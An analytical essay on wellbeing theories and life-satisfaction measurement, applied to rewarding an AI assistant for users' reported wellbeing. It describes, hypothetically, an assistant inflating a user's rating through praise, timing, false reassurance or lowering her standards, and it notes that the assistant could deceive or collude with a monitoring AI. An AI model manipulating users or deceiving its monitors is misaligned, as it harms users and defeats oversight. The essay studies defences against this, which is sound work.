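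Whether she is better off overall then depends on how much her contentment is worth compared with a true picture of her book. Some philosophers think such different goods can't be compared at all, but Heathwood disagrees and gives some easy cases. The pleasure of one lick of a lollipop is worth less than a lifelong understanding of quantum mechanics, and a wonderful snow day with friends is worth more than briefly having some idea why a student was late to class. Ana's case is harder, and a bare list of goods doesn't include their relative weights. A list theorist could avoid the comparison by holding that enjoyment is good only when its object is worthy of it, a move Heathwood describes when discussing a murderer's pleasure in his crimes. If the theorist extended this to pleasure in falsehoods, they could say that the reassurance did Ana no good at all.

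### Overruling the person

The main objection to objective-list theories is that they override people's own attitudes. Heathwood imagines Ira, a happy autistic man who spent his twenties keeping up friendships because people had told him he should. He got no pleasure from them and never needed them for anything. When he let them lapse, he wondered why he hadn't done it sooner. Heathwood concludes that the friendships did Ira no good, and that nothing can be good for a person in itself unless it involves some positive attitude of theirs. Philosophers call this second claim the resonance constraint.

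A list theorist could answer that Ira never really had friends, if friendship requires caring about it. But in another of Heathwood's cases, a student called Doualy reads that knowledge is good for people and dutifully learns about medieval Japan. Her knowledge is real, but it does not interest her, she never uses it, and she will never be glad to have it, so it is difficult to see how she has benefited.

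List theorists have two better replies. First, calling something good for a person doesn't give anyone permission to force it on them, especially if autonomy is also on the list. Second, people's attitudes can seem a poor guide to their good, as with the adaptive preferences discussed earlier. The philosopher John Rawls gives another example, a man who could be doing useful mathematics but wants only to count blades of grass. A desire theorist has to say that counting grass may be the best life for him. Heathwood accepts this and suggests that the life troubles us because it is so meaningless.

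The objection seems strong for Ira and Doualy, because nobody has tampered with their indifference. It is much weaker for Ana, since the assistant has spent weeks teaching her not to mind losing her friend. Her indifference can hardly show that the friendship was worthless to her when the dispute is about whether to trust that indifference.

### Goods that benefit only those who want them

Parfit ends by suggesting that each side may have seen only half of the truth. Perhaps what is good for people is to have knowledge, mutual love or an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting these things. Either half alone might have little or no value. Philosophers call this a hybrid theory. Fanciullo explains that it differs from a list that simply includes both friendship and enjoyment, because it requires a single good to meet more than one condition.

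On a hybrid theory, Ira and Doualy don't benefit from goods they don't care about, and the grass counter doesn't benefit from getting what he wants. The theory never counts something as a benefit to people who don't care about it, but it still overrides people when it implies that getting what they want doesn't benefit them. For this reason, Heathwood doubts that hybrid theories fully satisfy the intuition behind the resonance constraint.

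Some versions treat worthiness as a matter of degree. Heathwood suggests giving each thing a number for how worthy of desire it is, and one simple way to use that number is to multiply it by the strength of the desire. If friendship scores 1 and a word puzzle scores 0.1, Ana's desire for her friend, at strength 5, is worth 5 when fulfilled, while a craving for puzzles at strength 8 is worth only 0.8. This deals with planted cravings without appealing to global desires, though someone has to supply the scores.

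On Parfit's version, the false reassurance doesn't help Ana, because wanting an accurate book and believing she has one don't give her the knowledge she lacks. No longer wanting her old friend doesn't bring her any love either. But if the two made up and an assistant then talked her out of caring about the friendship, the friendship would lose most or all of its value to her, even if she and her friend still met every week.

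The same dependence means that persuasion can also benefit Ana. Suppose a neighbor has been fond of her for years, and she likes the neighbor well enough but has never much valued the friendship. The assistant reminds her of what the neighbor has done for her, and she comes to value the friendship. On a hybrid theory, she is now better off, and her answer of 8 reflects a real improvement. But an observer who knew only her circumstances and her reports would see what they saw in case (c), a higher number with the same job, book, and people around her.

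## Is there a stable evaluation behind the answer?

On a life-satisfaction theory, Ana's report can be wrong only if it fails to match her own verdict on her life, whereas a desire theorist or an objective-list theorist can call her 8 too high without asking what she thinks of her life. In case (a), praise just before the question raises her answer from 6 to 8. For a life-satisfaction theorist, the 8 is a misstatement only if Ana has a standing evaluation that the praise didn't change.

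Psychologists disagree about whether people generally have a stable evaluation of their lives. On one account, people already hold an evaluation and report it with more or less distortion when surveyed. On the other, they form one when asked, from whatever comes to mind. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, defend the second account. If they are right, Ana based her 8 partly on the praise and the next morning's 6 on something else, and neither number is the true one. She could still misreport an evaluation she had just formed, as in case (b), but the praise would affect the evaluation itself, and she would have no earlier one to misreport.

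### Asking about politics first

Some of the strongest evidence that a question's context affects the answer comes from Gallup's daily polling. In January 2008 Gallup began interviewing 1,000 Americans a night about their wellbeing. Because it was an election year, interviewers asked a few political questions just before the Cantril ladder. From 6 January 2009, a random half of each night's sample began with the ladder and skipped the political questions. Gallup ran this test for 90 nights, with about 45,000 people in each group.

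Those who had answered the political questions placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower, a difference only slightly smaller than that made by losing a job. On the night of President Obama's inauguration, when neither half heard any political questions, the gap was 0.15, which could easily be chance with 500 people on each side. The effect of the political questions was still present about sixteen questions after the ladder, when people who had answered them were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living.

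An average drop of 0.6 could come from three people in ten dropping two rungs while the rest stayed where they were. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that the effect varied a great deal. People who had just answered a question about the direction of the United States rated their own lives lower only if they disapproved of that direction. African Americans rated their lives higher after a question about Obama's performance. The political questions also made older people look better off relative to younger ones. So people's opinions of the country, good or bad, affected how they rated their own lives, and the effect wasn't simply annoyance at the questions.

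In April 2009 Gallup added a transition question between the political questions and the ladder question, asking people whether they were satisfied or dissatisfied with their personal life today. The gap fell from 0.6 of a rung to less than 0.1, and the World Happiness Report (2013) credits the transition question with removing over 80% of the effect. Gallup's unadjusted average had its largest jump in three years on the day the question was added. Incomes would have had to more than double to produce a real improvement of that size, judging by how ladder scores differ between rich and poor countries. Gallup later re-estimated its 2008 figures to account for the effect of the political questions, which raised the average from 6.5 to 6.8 and the share of Americans it classed as "thriving" from 45.1% to 48.9%.

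The transition question may have worked less well than these figures suggest. Only the politics group heard it, and it is itself about satisfaction. Someone who has just said they are satisfied may feel they should choose a fairly high rung. If so, the question could have closed part of the gap by pushing answers up, without removing any effect of the political questions. The World Happiness Report also warns that a question about personal life could make people think mainly of family and relationships when they rate their lives as a whole.

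Deaton and Stone describe the effects as "not easily removed", and later experiments support this. Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) found the same effect of a political question among 4,500 online workers. They tried three remedies that used extra questions or a few words to redirect people's attention, and one helped. In a nationally representative sample of 906 people, they found the effect again but no benefit from that remedy, though a sample that small could easily miss a partial improvement.

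Both accounts of how people answer can explain these results. If people have standing evaluations, the political questions distorted their reports of them, and the transition question removed the distortion. If people form a judgment only when asked, they based it partly on politics, and the transition question led them to draw on their personal lives instead. The experiment shows that answers depend on the setting, but not whether any setting reveals an evaluation that people already had.

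The group without politics may also have given a distorted answer. Asking the ladder question first is a context too, and people may forget things that matter to them when they answer in a few seconds. In a survey experiment with university students, *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction* found that asking about particular areas of life first raised the average answer to the overall question and made the answers less scattered and more reliable. A defender of standing evaluations could say that the earlier questions helped the students retrieve their real view. On that reasoning, someone who cares a lot about their country might also give a truer answer after a question about politics.

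### Moods, memories and marriages

The idea that people form their verdicts on the spot goes back to some small, famous experiments. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, 61 undergraduates vividly described a recent happy or sad event, and interviewers spoke to another 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People in a better mood said they were more satisfied with their lives. The effect of a bad mood disappeared when the researchers led people to attribute the mood to something irrelevant, such as the weather. People seemed to use their mood as a shortcut for judging their lives, and to stop once they saw that it was irrelevant. In another experiment that Schwarz and Strack describe, finding a dime also raised reported life satisfaction.

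Remembering something good does not always raise the answer. Schwarz and Strack report an experiment in which people recalled three good or three bad events and then rated their lives from 1 to 11:

| Events recalled | Rating after good events | Rating after bad events |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| At least five years old | 7.5 | 8.5 |

People apparently counted recent events as part of their present lives but compared their present lives with older events. An assistant could therefore try to raise Ana's rating by reminding her of a good recent week or a miserable year long ago.

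Question order can also change what people think they are being asked. When people rated their lives before their marriages, the two ratings correlated at 0.32. With the marriage question first, the correlation rose to 0.67, apparently because people again used whatever was in mind. But when the researchers kept the marriage question first and introduced the two questions together, as a pair about wellbeing, the correlation fell to 0.18. Schwarz and Strack's explanation is that people try not to repeat themselves in conversation, so after rating their marriages they took the second question to be about everything else. When researchers explicitly asked about life "aside from your marriage", the correlation was 0.20. People who heard the joint introduction may have had a stable view of their lives as a whole and left it out because they thought nobody had asked for it.

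The mood results deserve less weight than they once had. An experiment with 61 people, divided into several groups, will usually detect an effect only if it is large or if chance has made it look large. Later studies of very large surveys have found little or no effect of weather. In about a million Gallup interviews from 2008 to 2010, Americans reported more enjoyment and less stress at weekends than during the week, but their average place on the ladder hardly changed. If people generally based their rating on their current mood, the average should have risen at weekends too.

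In *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments*, participants rated their lives more than once during an ordinary interview, and also over intervals of up to four years. What they talked about between ratings had only a small effect on the later one. Gallup's political questions show that context effects can be large even in a large sample. But there is no good reason to think that whatever a person happened to be discussing will move their answer by a point or two.

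### What repeated answers can show

If Ana has a standing evaluation, she should give similar answers when little has changed. Schwarz and Strack cite evidence that people often don't. Correlations between one answer and the next were usually around 0.40, and no higher than 0.60 even when interviewers asked the same question twice within an hour. *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (Krueger and Schkade, 2007) reports a correlation of 0.59 for 229 women interviewed twice, two weeks apart.

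Replication Index, a blog about psychological research, replies that a single question about almost anything gives results like these. Its usual figure for one self-report question is about 0.6, give or take 0.2. A low correlation might therefore mean that people express a steady opinion rather carelessly. To see how much carelessness this allows, suppose that each answer is the sum of a stable part T and a random error:

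R₁ = T + ε₁ and R₂ = T + ε₂

If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T, the correlation between the two answers is the share of the variance between people that comes from T. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 4, of which 2.4 is stable and 1.6 is error, so the error has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A woman with a stable level of 6 would often say 5 or 7 because of error alone, and a rise from 6 to 8 between two interviews, as in Ana's case, would not be unusual.

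T is whatever stays the same from one interview to the next, including people's circumstances, temperament and habits in using scales, so it need not be an evaluation. Schwarz and Strack can also explain stable answers. Some concerns come to mind whenever a person thinks about their life, so someone who forms a new judgment each time will often reach much the same one. Neither a high nor a low correlation between interviews therefore shows whether people have a stored view of their lives.

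Other predictions also fail to separate the accounts. Schwarz and Strack had no data on people in the middle of a divorce, but they expect a question about marriage to have little effect on them, because they would be thinking about their marriage anyway. Someone who believes in standing evaluations would also expect little effect, since people going through a divorce have probably reached a view of how their lives are going.

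Whether there is a stable evaluation may also vary from person to person. *Understanding short-term variability in life satisfaction* proposes that some people let their current emotions affect how they judge their lives, while others keep the two separate. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* points out that context effects don't rule out more stable sources of information. If people do differ in this way, the same praise might change one user's judgment of their life but not another's.

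A life-satisfaction theorist could treat a standing evaluation as a tendency to reach a certain verdict when asked, rather than as a stored opinion. Ana tends to rate her life at about 6, and the praise doesn't change this, since she is back at 6 the next morning. This is a sensible way to reconcile the theory with Schwarz and Strack's psychology, but it is again hard to say which settings reveal the tendency. The theorist might choose the settings Ana ordinarily encounters, but if her assistant praises her every day, those settings include praise.

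### What people take the numbers to mean

People's answers depend not only on whether they have an evaluation to report, but also on what they take the numbers to mean. In the British experiment mentioned at the start, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024, *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*) randomly assigned 1,581 adults to five versions of the question, then asked them to describe the top of the scale in their own words.

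With the standard ladder, 17.3% of the words people used were about power or money. The share was about 11% without the ladder, and 7% when the researchers also dropped the terms "bottom" and "top". It was about 5% in a version where 10 stood for the most harmonious life. Even with the standard ladder, most of the words were about other things, so people weren't simply reporting their income.

The researchers also asked which number people would most like to be at. Fewer than a third of those who saw the standard ladder chose 10, although the instructions define 10 as the best possible life for them. Their average choice was 8.4, compared with 8.9 without the ladder. Their choices make more sense if they took the top of the ladder to mean something like being very rich, and preferred an easier or more sociable life. Such people might not consider a move from 8 to 9 an improvement.

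The wording could have changed the criteria people used to judge their lives, or only what they thought a 10 meant. To tell which happened, we would need to measure separately how people use the scale.

### Measuring scale use

*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses calibration questions to measure differences in how people use rating scales. These questions should have the same true answer for everyone. For example, participants see a gray circle and rate how dark it is from 0 to 100. If one person rates the same circle 60 and another rates it 75, the difference probably lies in how they use the numbers. In a sample of 3,358 online workers, people who gave higher ratings on the calibration questions also tended to rate their own wellbeing higher.

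The researchers found that they could describe each person's scale use fairly well with a straight line:

R = a + bx

A person's report is a + bx, where x is the number an average respondent would give, a is the person's shifter, and b is their stretcher. Suppose Beth has a shifter of 10 and a stretcher of 1, while Carl has a shifter of 30 and a stretcher of 0.5. When the average person would say 60, Beth says 70 and Carl says 60. When the average person would say 80, Beth says 90 and Carl says 70. If both improve by 20 points on the average person's scale, Beth's answer rises by 20 and Carl's by 10. A developer who rewarded higher reports would see twice as much success with Beth as with Carl.

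Benjamin and colleagues estimated shifters and stretchers from 18 calibration questions and found large differences between people in both. Age, sex and similar characteristics accounted for only a small part of these differences. Removing the effects of scale use and random error cut the variance in reported wellbeing by more than half, so the raw answers make wellbeing look more unequal than it is. The adjustment barely changed the relationship between life satisfaction and demographic characteristics, because people use the scale in similar ways around the average life-satisfaction answer. They differ more around the average anxiety answer, so the adjustment changed some conclusions about anxiety.

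Scale use also changes over time. Between surveys typically seven weeks apart, nearly 90% of the variation in people's stretchers persisted, but only about half of the variation in their shifters did. An unexplained rise in someone's monthly reports could come from a drift toward using higher numbers in general, even if they space the numbers as evenly as Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiments suggest.

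Gray circles would not help with case (b), because hearing that people in her position usually answer 8 gives Ana no reason to see circles as darker. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the differences in scale use are general, appearing across many kinds of question. The rest are specific to a subject, as is the remark about people like Ana.

A researcher would need calibration questions about lives to detect a change that is specific to life satisfaction. Surveys sometimes use vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, and ask respondents how satisfied each person is. Vignettes have known problems. Benjamin and colleagues mention that respondents may differ in their sympathy for the person described, or fill in missing details from their own lives.

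Vignettes have a further problem when someone is trying to influence standards. Suppose Ana reads about a healthy woman with a steady income and no close friends. After the remark in case (b), she might raise her rating of the woman's life from 6 to 8 because she has learned to call such a life an 8. After the weeks of persuasion in case (c), she might raise it by the same amount because she now thinks such a life is better. A researcher who treated every change in vignette ratings as a change in scale use would subtract the increase from Ana's report about her own life in both cases. According to unrestricted life-satisfaction theory, this correction is right in case (b) but wrong in case (c), where Ana's standing evaluation has gone up.

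### The Tongan migrants

In *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, Fabian (2021) discusses a natural experiment in which the same ambiguity arises without anyone trying to influence the answers. New Zealand gives some visas to Tongans by lottery, and about one applicant in ten succeeds. Stillman and colleagues surveyed winners and losers two to five years later, asking them to place themselves on a ten-step ladder with the poorest at the bottom and the rich at the top. The migrants had higher incomes than the losers but placed themselves no higher. However, they placed their old lives in Tonga an average of 0.75 steps below their new ones.

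Because the lottery was random, the two groups should have started out alike. Suppose for simplicity that both would have rated their lives a 5 before the draw, and that the losers' lives and answers then stayed the same. The losers still rate life in Tonga a 5, while the migrants now rate it a 4.25.

Faulty memory could explain part of this. Fabian describes an experiment in which students took a study-skills course that did them no measurable good. Those who rated their skills at 6 at the end remembered rating them at 4 at the beginning, apparently because they assumed a course must help. Migrants may similarly assume that moving must have made them richer, and so rate their past too low. But faulty memory can't explain why migrants who really are richer place themselves no higher today than those who stayed behind.

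That leaves two explanations. The migrants may have raised their standards for being well off because they now live among wealthier people. Or they may judge their lives as they always did but give the same life a lower number, because they have seen how much wealthier people can be. The question was about wealth, but Fabian asks what would follow if a ladder for life satisfaction gave the same results. In the table below, moving improves the migrants' lives by 0.75 points, judged by the standards they had in Tonga.

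| | Standing evaluation | Answer for present life | Answer for old life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before moving | 5 | 5 | |
| After moving, with nothing else changed | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5 |
| After moving, with higher standards | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| After moving, with stricter scale use | 5.75 | 5 | 4.25 |

The answers in the last two rows are identical, but a life-satisfaction theorist has to interpret them differently. If the migrants raised their standards, their standing evaluation is back at 5, so they are no better off than before and their answer is accurate. If they instead became stricter in how they assign numbers, they are 0.75 points better off, but their answer doesn't show the improvement.

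Only the change in scale use is report-only influence. It lowers the migrants' answer from 5.75 to 5 and leaves their wellbeing at 5.75. The change in standards lowers both. (The move as a whole isn't report-only on either explanation, because it doesn't change the number.)

Fabian argues that the migrants would surely say yes if asked whether they were on a higher step than before, and that the numbers don't reflect this improvement. They probably would say yes, but that doesn't show that only their scale use has changed. People with higher standards would say yes too, because by those standards their old lives were worse. The theorist then has to accept that the migrants are no better off than before, even though every one of them may prefer the new life to the old one.

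Fabian's own surveys run into the same difficulty. He asked 278 master's students and 1,050 other Australians to graph their life satisfaction over the past ten years, rate their lives now, and say what number they would have given ten years ago. This is a clever way to deal with faulty memory, because people rely on the same memories for the graph and the numbers. One person's graph rose by 5 points although the two numbers were the same. On Fabian's loosest definition, 157 people, or 11.8%, showed a mismatch like this, and he grants that many of them may have answered reasonably. But someone who draws a graph today will probably judge the whole decade by today's standards, whereas the number they would have given ten years ago depends on the standards they had then. The graph and the numbers can therefore disagree without any change in how the person uses the scale.

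Fabian uses "scale norming" for several things, including thinking mainly about one's business in one survey and one's family in the next, and comparing one's life first with what is realistic and then with the lives of celebrities. Someone who switches from business to family has changed what they consider when judging their life, but perhaps not what an 8 means. Fabian distinguishes scale norming from adaptation, in which people actually come to feel better about something, such as a scar they have grown used to. Both can produce the same series of numbers, as can practicing gratitude, which he says can change the standard by which people judge their lives and make them feel better as a result.

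People's explanations sometimes make it easier to interpret a change in their ratings. Fabian retells a case from research on illness in which a man early in his chemotherapy said that gardening, his hobby, had become very difficult and that his illness limited his leisure "quite a bit". Four weeks later he could no longer garden at all and had taken up reading, and he said that his illness limited him "a little". His remarks suggest that he had stopped counting gardening among the things he might be doing, but not that he had changed what he meant by "a little".

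Asking Ana why she said 8 might be equally informative. If she answered, "That's what people like me usually say," it would suggest that she was using the scale differently and, on a life-satisfaction theory, that only her report had been influenced. If she answered, "I've realized I don't need a close friend," it would suggest that her standards had changed and, on the unrestricted version of the theory, that her wellbeing had really improved. Her explanation would be less useful if the assistant had praised her. In the early mood experiments, people discounted the effect of gloomy weather only after the researchers drew their attention to it. Ana might similarly talk sincerely about how well her work is going without noticing that the assistant had just told her so.

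## What a penalty on report-only influence assumes

A developer who trains an assistant on thousands of monthly answers can't ask every user to explain their answer, and Ana's explanation might leave out the assistant's influence anyway. The developer could instead change the reward so that the assistant gets nothing for changing a user's report without changing their wellbeing.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should offer at least one version of their language models optimized for long-term wellbeing instead of for approval of the next reply. It suggests evaluating that version with established questionnaires, including one on life satisfaction, and with follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers could also train on the follow-ups once someone had validated them. Waiting would remove the effect of praise given just before the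 question, since Ana's rating is back at 6 by the next morning. It would do little about lower standards or a false belief, either of which could last for years.

### Penalizing the gap between two measures

Suppose the developer has a second measure of Ana's wellbeing, M, on the same scale as her report, R. Whenever the report is the higher of the two, the developer subtracts a penalty:

reward = R − λ(R − M)

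where λ sets the size of the penalty. If praise raises her report from 6 to 8 while M stays at 6, a λ of 1 takes back both points and the reward stays at 6. If the repaired friendship raises both measures to 8, there is no gap and the reward is 8.

A weaker penalty still rewards the assistant for praise. With λ at 0.5, the reward after praise is 7. A stronger penalty can reward the assistant for lowering Ana's mood. Suppose she comes home from her sister's wedding in high spirits and is about to say 8, while M is still 6. With λ at 2, her 8 would give the assistant a reward of only 4, and it could get 6 by dampening her spirits before it asked. Setting λ to exactly 1 avoids both problems, but R then cancels out of the formula and the reward is simply M. The assistant therefore gets the full reward for anything that raises M to the level of the report.

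So M has to be something the assistant can't also influence. A life-satisfaction theorist might use a second interview in a neutral setting, and a hedonist might ask Ana how she feels at random times of day. But an assistant that talks to her every day can probably influence those answers too. Lowering her standards would raise her answer in the second interview as much as in the first, so no gap would appear. Her old friend's answer about whether the two of them still meet would be harder to influence, but it covers only one part of her life.

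The developer could also have a second AI system read the conversations and estimate how Ana is really doing. Ward, Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, in which a helper system advises a person on what feedback to give the system in training. They point out that the system in training still has an incentive to deceive the person, and now has one to deceive the helper too. The two systems might also collude.

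Noise is a smaller problem. If the two measures are as unreliable as single life-satisfaction questions tend to be, they will differ by about 1.4 points on average even when nobody has influenced either one. The noise would mostly average out over many users, but a gap between one user's two measures in a single month is poor evidence of manipulation.

### Leaving a path out of the reward

Another approach needs no second measure of wellbeing. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) consider an algorithm that chooses posts for a social media site and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the algorithm can earn more reward by changing those opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions, so that changing those opinions earns it nothing.

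*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) developed the general theory. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if controlling that variable is a means to its reward. A designer can check whether such an incentive is possible by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then looking for a chain of arrows from the system's action, through the variable, to the reward.

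Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply this to what they call delicate parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to specify good values for. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Ana's standards seem to be another, since a developer would struggle to write down how much a person ought to want from life, and might have no business doing so. Under a path-specific objective, nobody has to write it down. The developer computes the reward as if her standards were whatever they would have been had the assistant taken some default action instead:

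score(a) = R(a, Z(d)) − R(d, Z(d))

Here a is the assistant's action, d is the default action, and Z(d) is the value the delicate variable would have under the default. The first term is the report Ana would give if everything except the delicate variable responded to the assistant's action. The second is the report she would give under the default, so the score is the gain in her report over the default. An ordinary reward would use R(a, Z(a)), which lets the delicate variable respond too.

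Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but someone standing next to a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is the delicate variable, the agent's reward is computed as if the person were still on the short path, where that path earns nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

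This makes the agent indifferent to the delicate variable, not protective of it. Ward and colleagues compare path-specific objectives with penalties on a system's overall impact on its user's preferences. A system with an impact penalty would have an incentive to stop the user from developing new interests, because the penalty applies to any change from the baseline. A path-specific objective creates no incentive to encourage or prevent new interests.

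### Three ways to raise Ana's answer

In this invented example, the assistant by default answers Ana's questions and asks about her life satisfaction on the first of each month. The developer is comparing three other actions. Helping with the friendship would add 0.5 to her answer through her circumstances. Waiting for a cheerful moment to ask would add 0.7 through the context of the question. Persuading her to expect less would add 1.2 through her standards. Cutting a path means computing the score as if the action had no effect along that path.

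| Action | No path cut | Context cut | Context and standards cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the friendship | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Time the question | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower her standards | **1.2** | **1.2** | 0 |

With no path cut, the assistant scores highest by lowering Ana's standards. Cutting context means predicting the answer she would give on the first of the month, regardless of when the assistant actually asks. The assistant then can't raise its score by timing the question, but lowering her standards still scores highest. Cutting standards as well means predicting how she would rate her life by the standards she would have had under the default, so helping with the friendship scores highest. If the assistant lowered her standards anyway, her actual answer would still rise by 1.2, but that rise would not add to the assistant's score.

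Each action in the example works through one path, but a real action can work through several. After the reconciliation, Ana might find that friendship matters more to her than she had thought, which might add another 0.3 to her answer. Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrows into the delicate variable from the person's circumstances as well as from the system's action, so the extra 0.3 wouldn't count. Helping would still score highest, but the system would get no reward for part of what may be a real benefit.

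### Which paths to cut

The arithmetic doesn't show whether the developer should cut standards, because that depends on what wellbeing is. An unrestricted life-satisfaction theorist would cut context and scale use, since both can change the number while Ana's standing evaluation stays the same. The theorist would leave standards alone, because on this theory lowering them is the best thing the assistant could do for Ana, and the middle column of the table gives the right answer. Someone who thinks a close friend is good for Ana whatever she expects from life would cut standards too.

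Sumner's authenticity condition is harder to express as a cut, because it concerns how Ana's standards changed. Open and sly persuasion both affect the same variable, so the developer would need a separate arrow for each and a way to tell which one a given conversation had used.

If the developer treats Ana's beliefs as delicate, the assistant can't raise its score by falsely assuring her that her town history is accurate, but it also scores nothing for repairing her friendship with an old friend. Her circumstances affect her evaluation only through her beliefs, so if the model holds all of them at their default values, then in the model she still thinks that her friend isn't speaking to her.

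*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes an extreme case of this. In one game, removing an agent's influence on another agent's decision during training led it to play well without deceiving. In a second game, where the other agent had to bet on the value of a variable, removing that influence made every strategy equally good, so the agents had nothing to learn.

A more selective cut could remove the direct arrow from the assistant's words to Ana's beliefs but keep the arrow from the friendship to her beliefs. The false reassurance would then score zero, and the reconciliation would still score 0.5. But the cut would also remove the direct effect of true statements on her beliefs. If a reader wrote to say how much the book had meant to him, the assistant would earn nothing for telling Ana, although on many theories the news would do her good.

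Cuts only remove effects from the report, so they can't add benefits that never reached it. An assistant that secretly had the errors in Ana's book corrected would score zero whatever the developer had cut, although most desire theories would count the corrections as a benefit to her.

This is a serious limitation for a hedonist, who wants to know how Ana feels. If lower standards helped Ana sleep, the hedonist would want to count the better sleep but not the revised verdict. Cutting standards removes both from the score, while leaving them in gives the assistant a credit of 1.2 even if Ana sleeps as badly as before.

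If the developer counts only the part of the rise that passes through Ana's feelings, the result will reflect how much her verdict responds to her feelings, which may be very little in someone who judges her life mainly by her work. So the hedonist needs to replace R with a measure of feeling. The developer would then have to decide on cuts for the new measure, since the assistant could also influence how Ana reports her feelings.

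### When the verdict is the wellbeing

A path-specific score holds one variable fixed while others change. This makes sense only if someone could, at least in principle, set the variables separately. The philosopher James Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, calls this requirement independent fixability. A set of variables satisfies it if it is possible to set each one to any value it can take individually, whatever values the others are set to. A combination of values that the laws of nature prevent can still count as possible in this sense, but one that contradicts itself can't.

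Woodward takes an example from the philosopher David Lewis in which one variable records whether a person says hello and another records whether the person says it loudly. Nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello, so the variables fail the test and neither can cause the other. Wanting a beer and drinking one pass the test, since people sometimes do either without the other.

Variables can also pass the test when they are closely entangled in practice. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane affects the membrane's channels, and the currents through those channels affect the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at chosen levels while they measured how the channels responded. Ana's standards and circumstances are similarly entangled. Nobody has a device that holds standards fixed, but changing her circumstances while her standards stay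 the same involves no contradiction.

But if unrestricted life-satisfaction theory is true, her evaluation can't rise to 8 while her wellbeing stays at 6, just as she can't say hello loudly without saying hello. A penalty on influence that raises her evaluation without raising her wellbeing would therefore never apply, even if a developer's diagram showed the two in separate boxes.

Treating the evaluation itself as delicate would be worse. Repairing the friendship and lowering Ana's standards would both score zero, because both work by raising E, which would be held at its default value. Timing the question affects only the occasion judgment, so it would keep its 0.7. The only action with a positive score would then be the one that, according to the theory, does Ana no good.

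The developer can avoid this by drawing a single box for Ana's evaluation, accepting that the evaluation is her wellbeing, and cutting only the paths that bypass it. More generally, *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) describes a way to reason about causes when some facts supervene on others, meaning that they can't differ unless the others do. The developer could calculate wellbeing from the variables that make it up instead of setting it separately.

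But this means the developer needs a theory of wellbeing before drawing the diagram. If hedonism is true, feeling and evaluation can have separate boxes, because Ana could feel wretched and still think well of her life. If contentment is one of several goods on an objective list, making her more contented without changing her wellbeing would require some other good in her life to get worse.

### The default and the missing data

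A developer who has settled on a theory and a set of cuts still has to make several assumptions, most of which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge:

- The diagram contains the right variables and the right arrows.
- Someone can observe the delicate variable, at least in part.
- There is a suitable default action to compare with.
- The developer can estimate effects along separate paths.
- The delicate variable is stable, meaning that influence without any incentive behind it is unlikely to do harm.

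The penalty requires observing the variable it targets. This is awkward for a life-satisfaction theorist, who wants to penalize changes in how people use the response scale but not changes in the standards by which they judge their lives. The Tongan migrants' answers were equally consistent with either change.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate what the delicate variable would have been under the default. The developer can simulate how Ana's standards would have developed with an assistant that everyone trusts, apply a rule about how people's standards usually change, or assume her standards would have stayed as they are now. The last option is the simplest and works if standards change slowly.

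Researchers who measure persuasion also need a default. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares an AI model's effect on people's beliefs with that of a static flip card. That is a sensible comparison for a single experiment, but it is less clear what Ana would have done in a year without the assistant. She might have talked more to her sister, used another company's assistant, or spent more evenings alone, and her standards might have developed differently in each case.

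The choice can affect the scores a lot. If Ana would have stopped caring about close friendship under the default, the model might predict that repairing the friendship would add only 0.1 to her answer. The assistant would then earn very little for helping, even if the real Ana still missed her friend badly.

The effects are also hard to estimate. An experiment could reveal R(a, Z(a)) and R(d, Z(d)) by randomly assigning users to the weeks of persuasion or to the default. But the score depends on R(a, Z(d)), the answer of someone who has been through the persuasion but has the standards she would have had without it. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't identify such quantities without further assumptions, except for effects over a single step. The difficulty arises when something lies on both a permitted path and a forbidden one, as the friendship does if it both improves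 Ana's life and changes what she expects from it.

Records of ordinary use are even harder to interpret. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that users' aims can influence both what they ask an AI model and which of its responses they prefer. Similarly, people who ask for help with a reconciliation may already be getting over the quarrel. Their life-satisfaction ratings might have risen without the assistant's help, in which case the developer would overestimate its effect.

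*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how cutting a path can fail even when the diagram looks right. A mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who uses either a plain sword or a flashy, expensive mace that is no better. Losing to the mace makes the player overrate maces and also teaches the player how to use one. The developer cuts the path through the player's ranking of the weapons. But the ranking and the knowledge always change together, so the developer can't tell from the data what a player who had learned about maces without overrating them would buy. An algorithm that predicts purchases from knowledge fits the data just as well as one that predicts them from rankings. If the algorithm happens to use knowledge, it will keep recommending the mace as if the path had never been cut.

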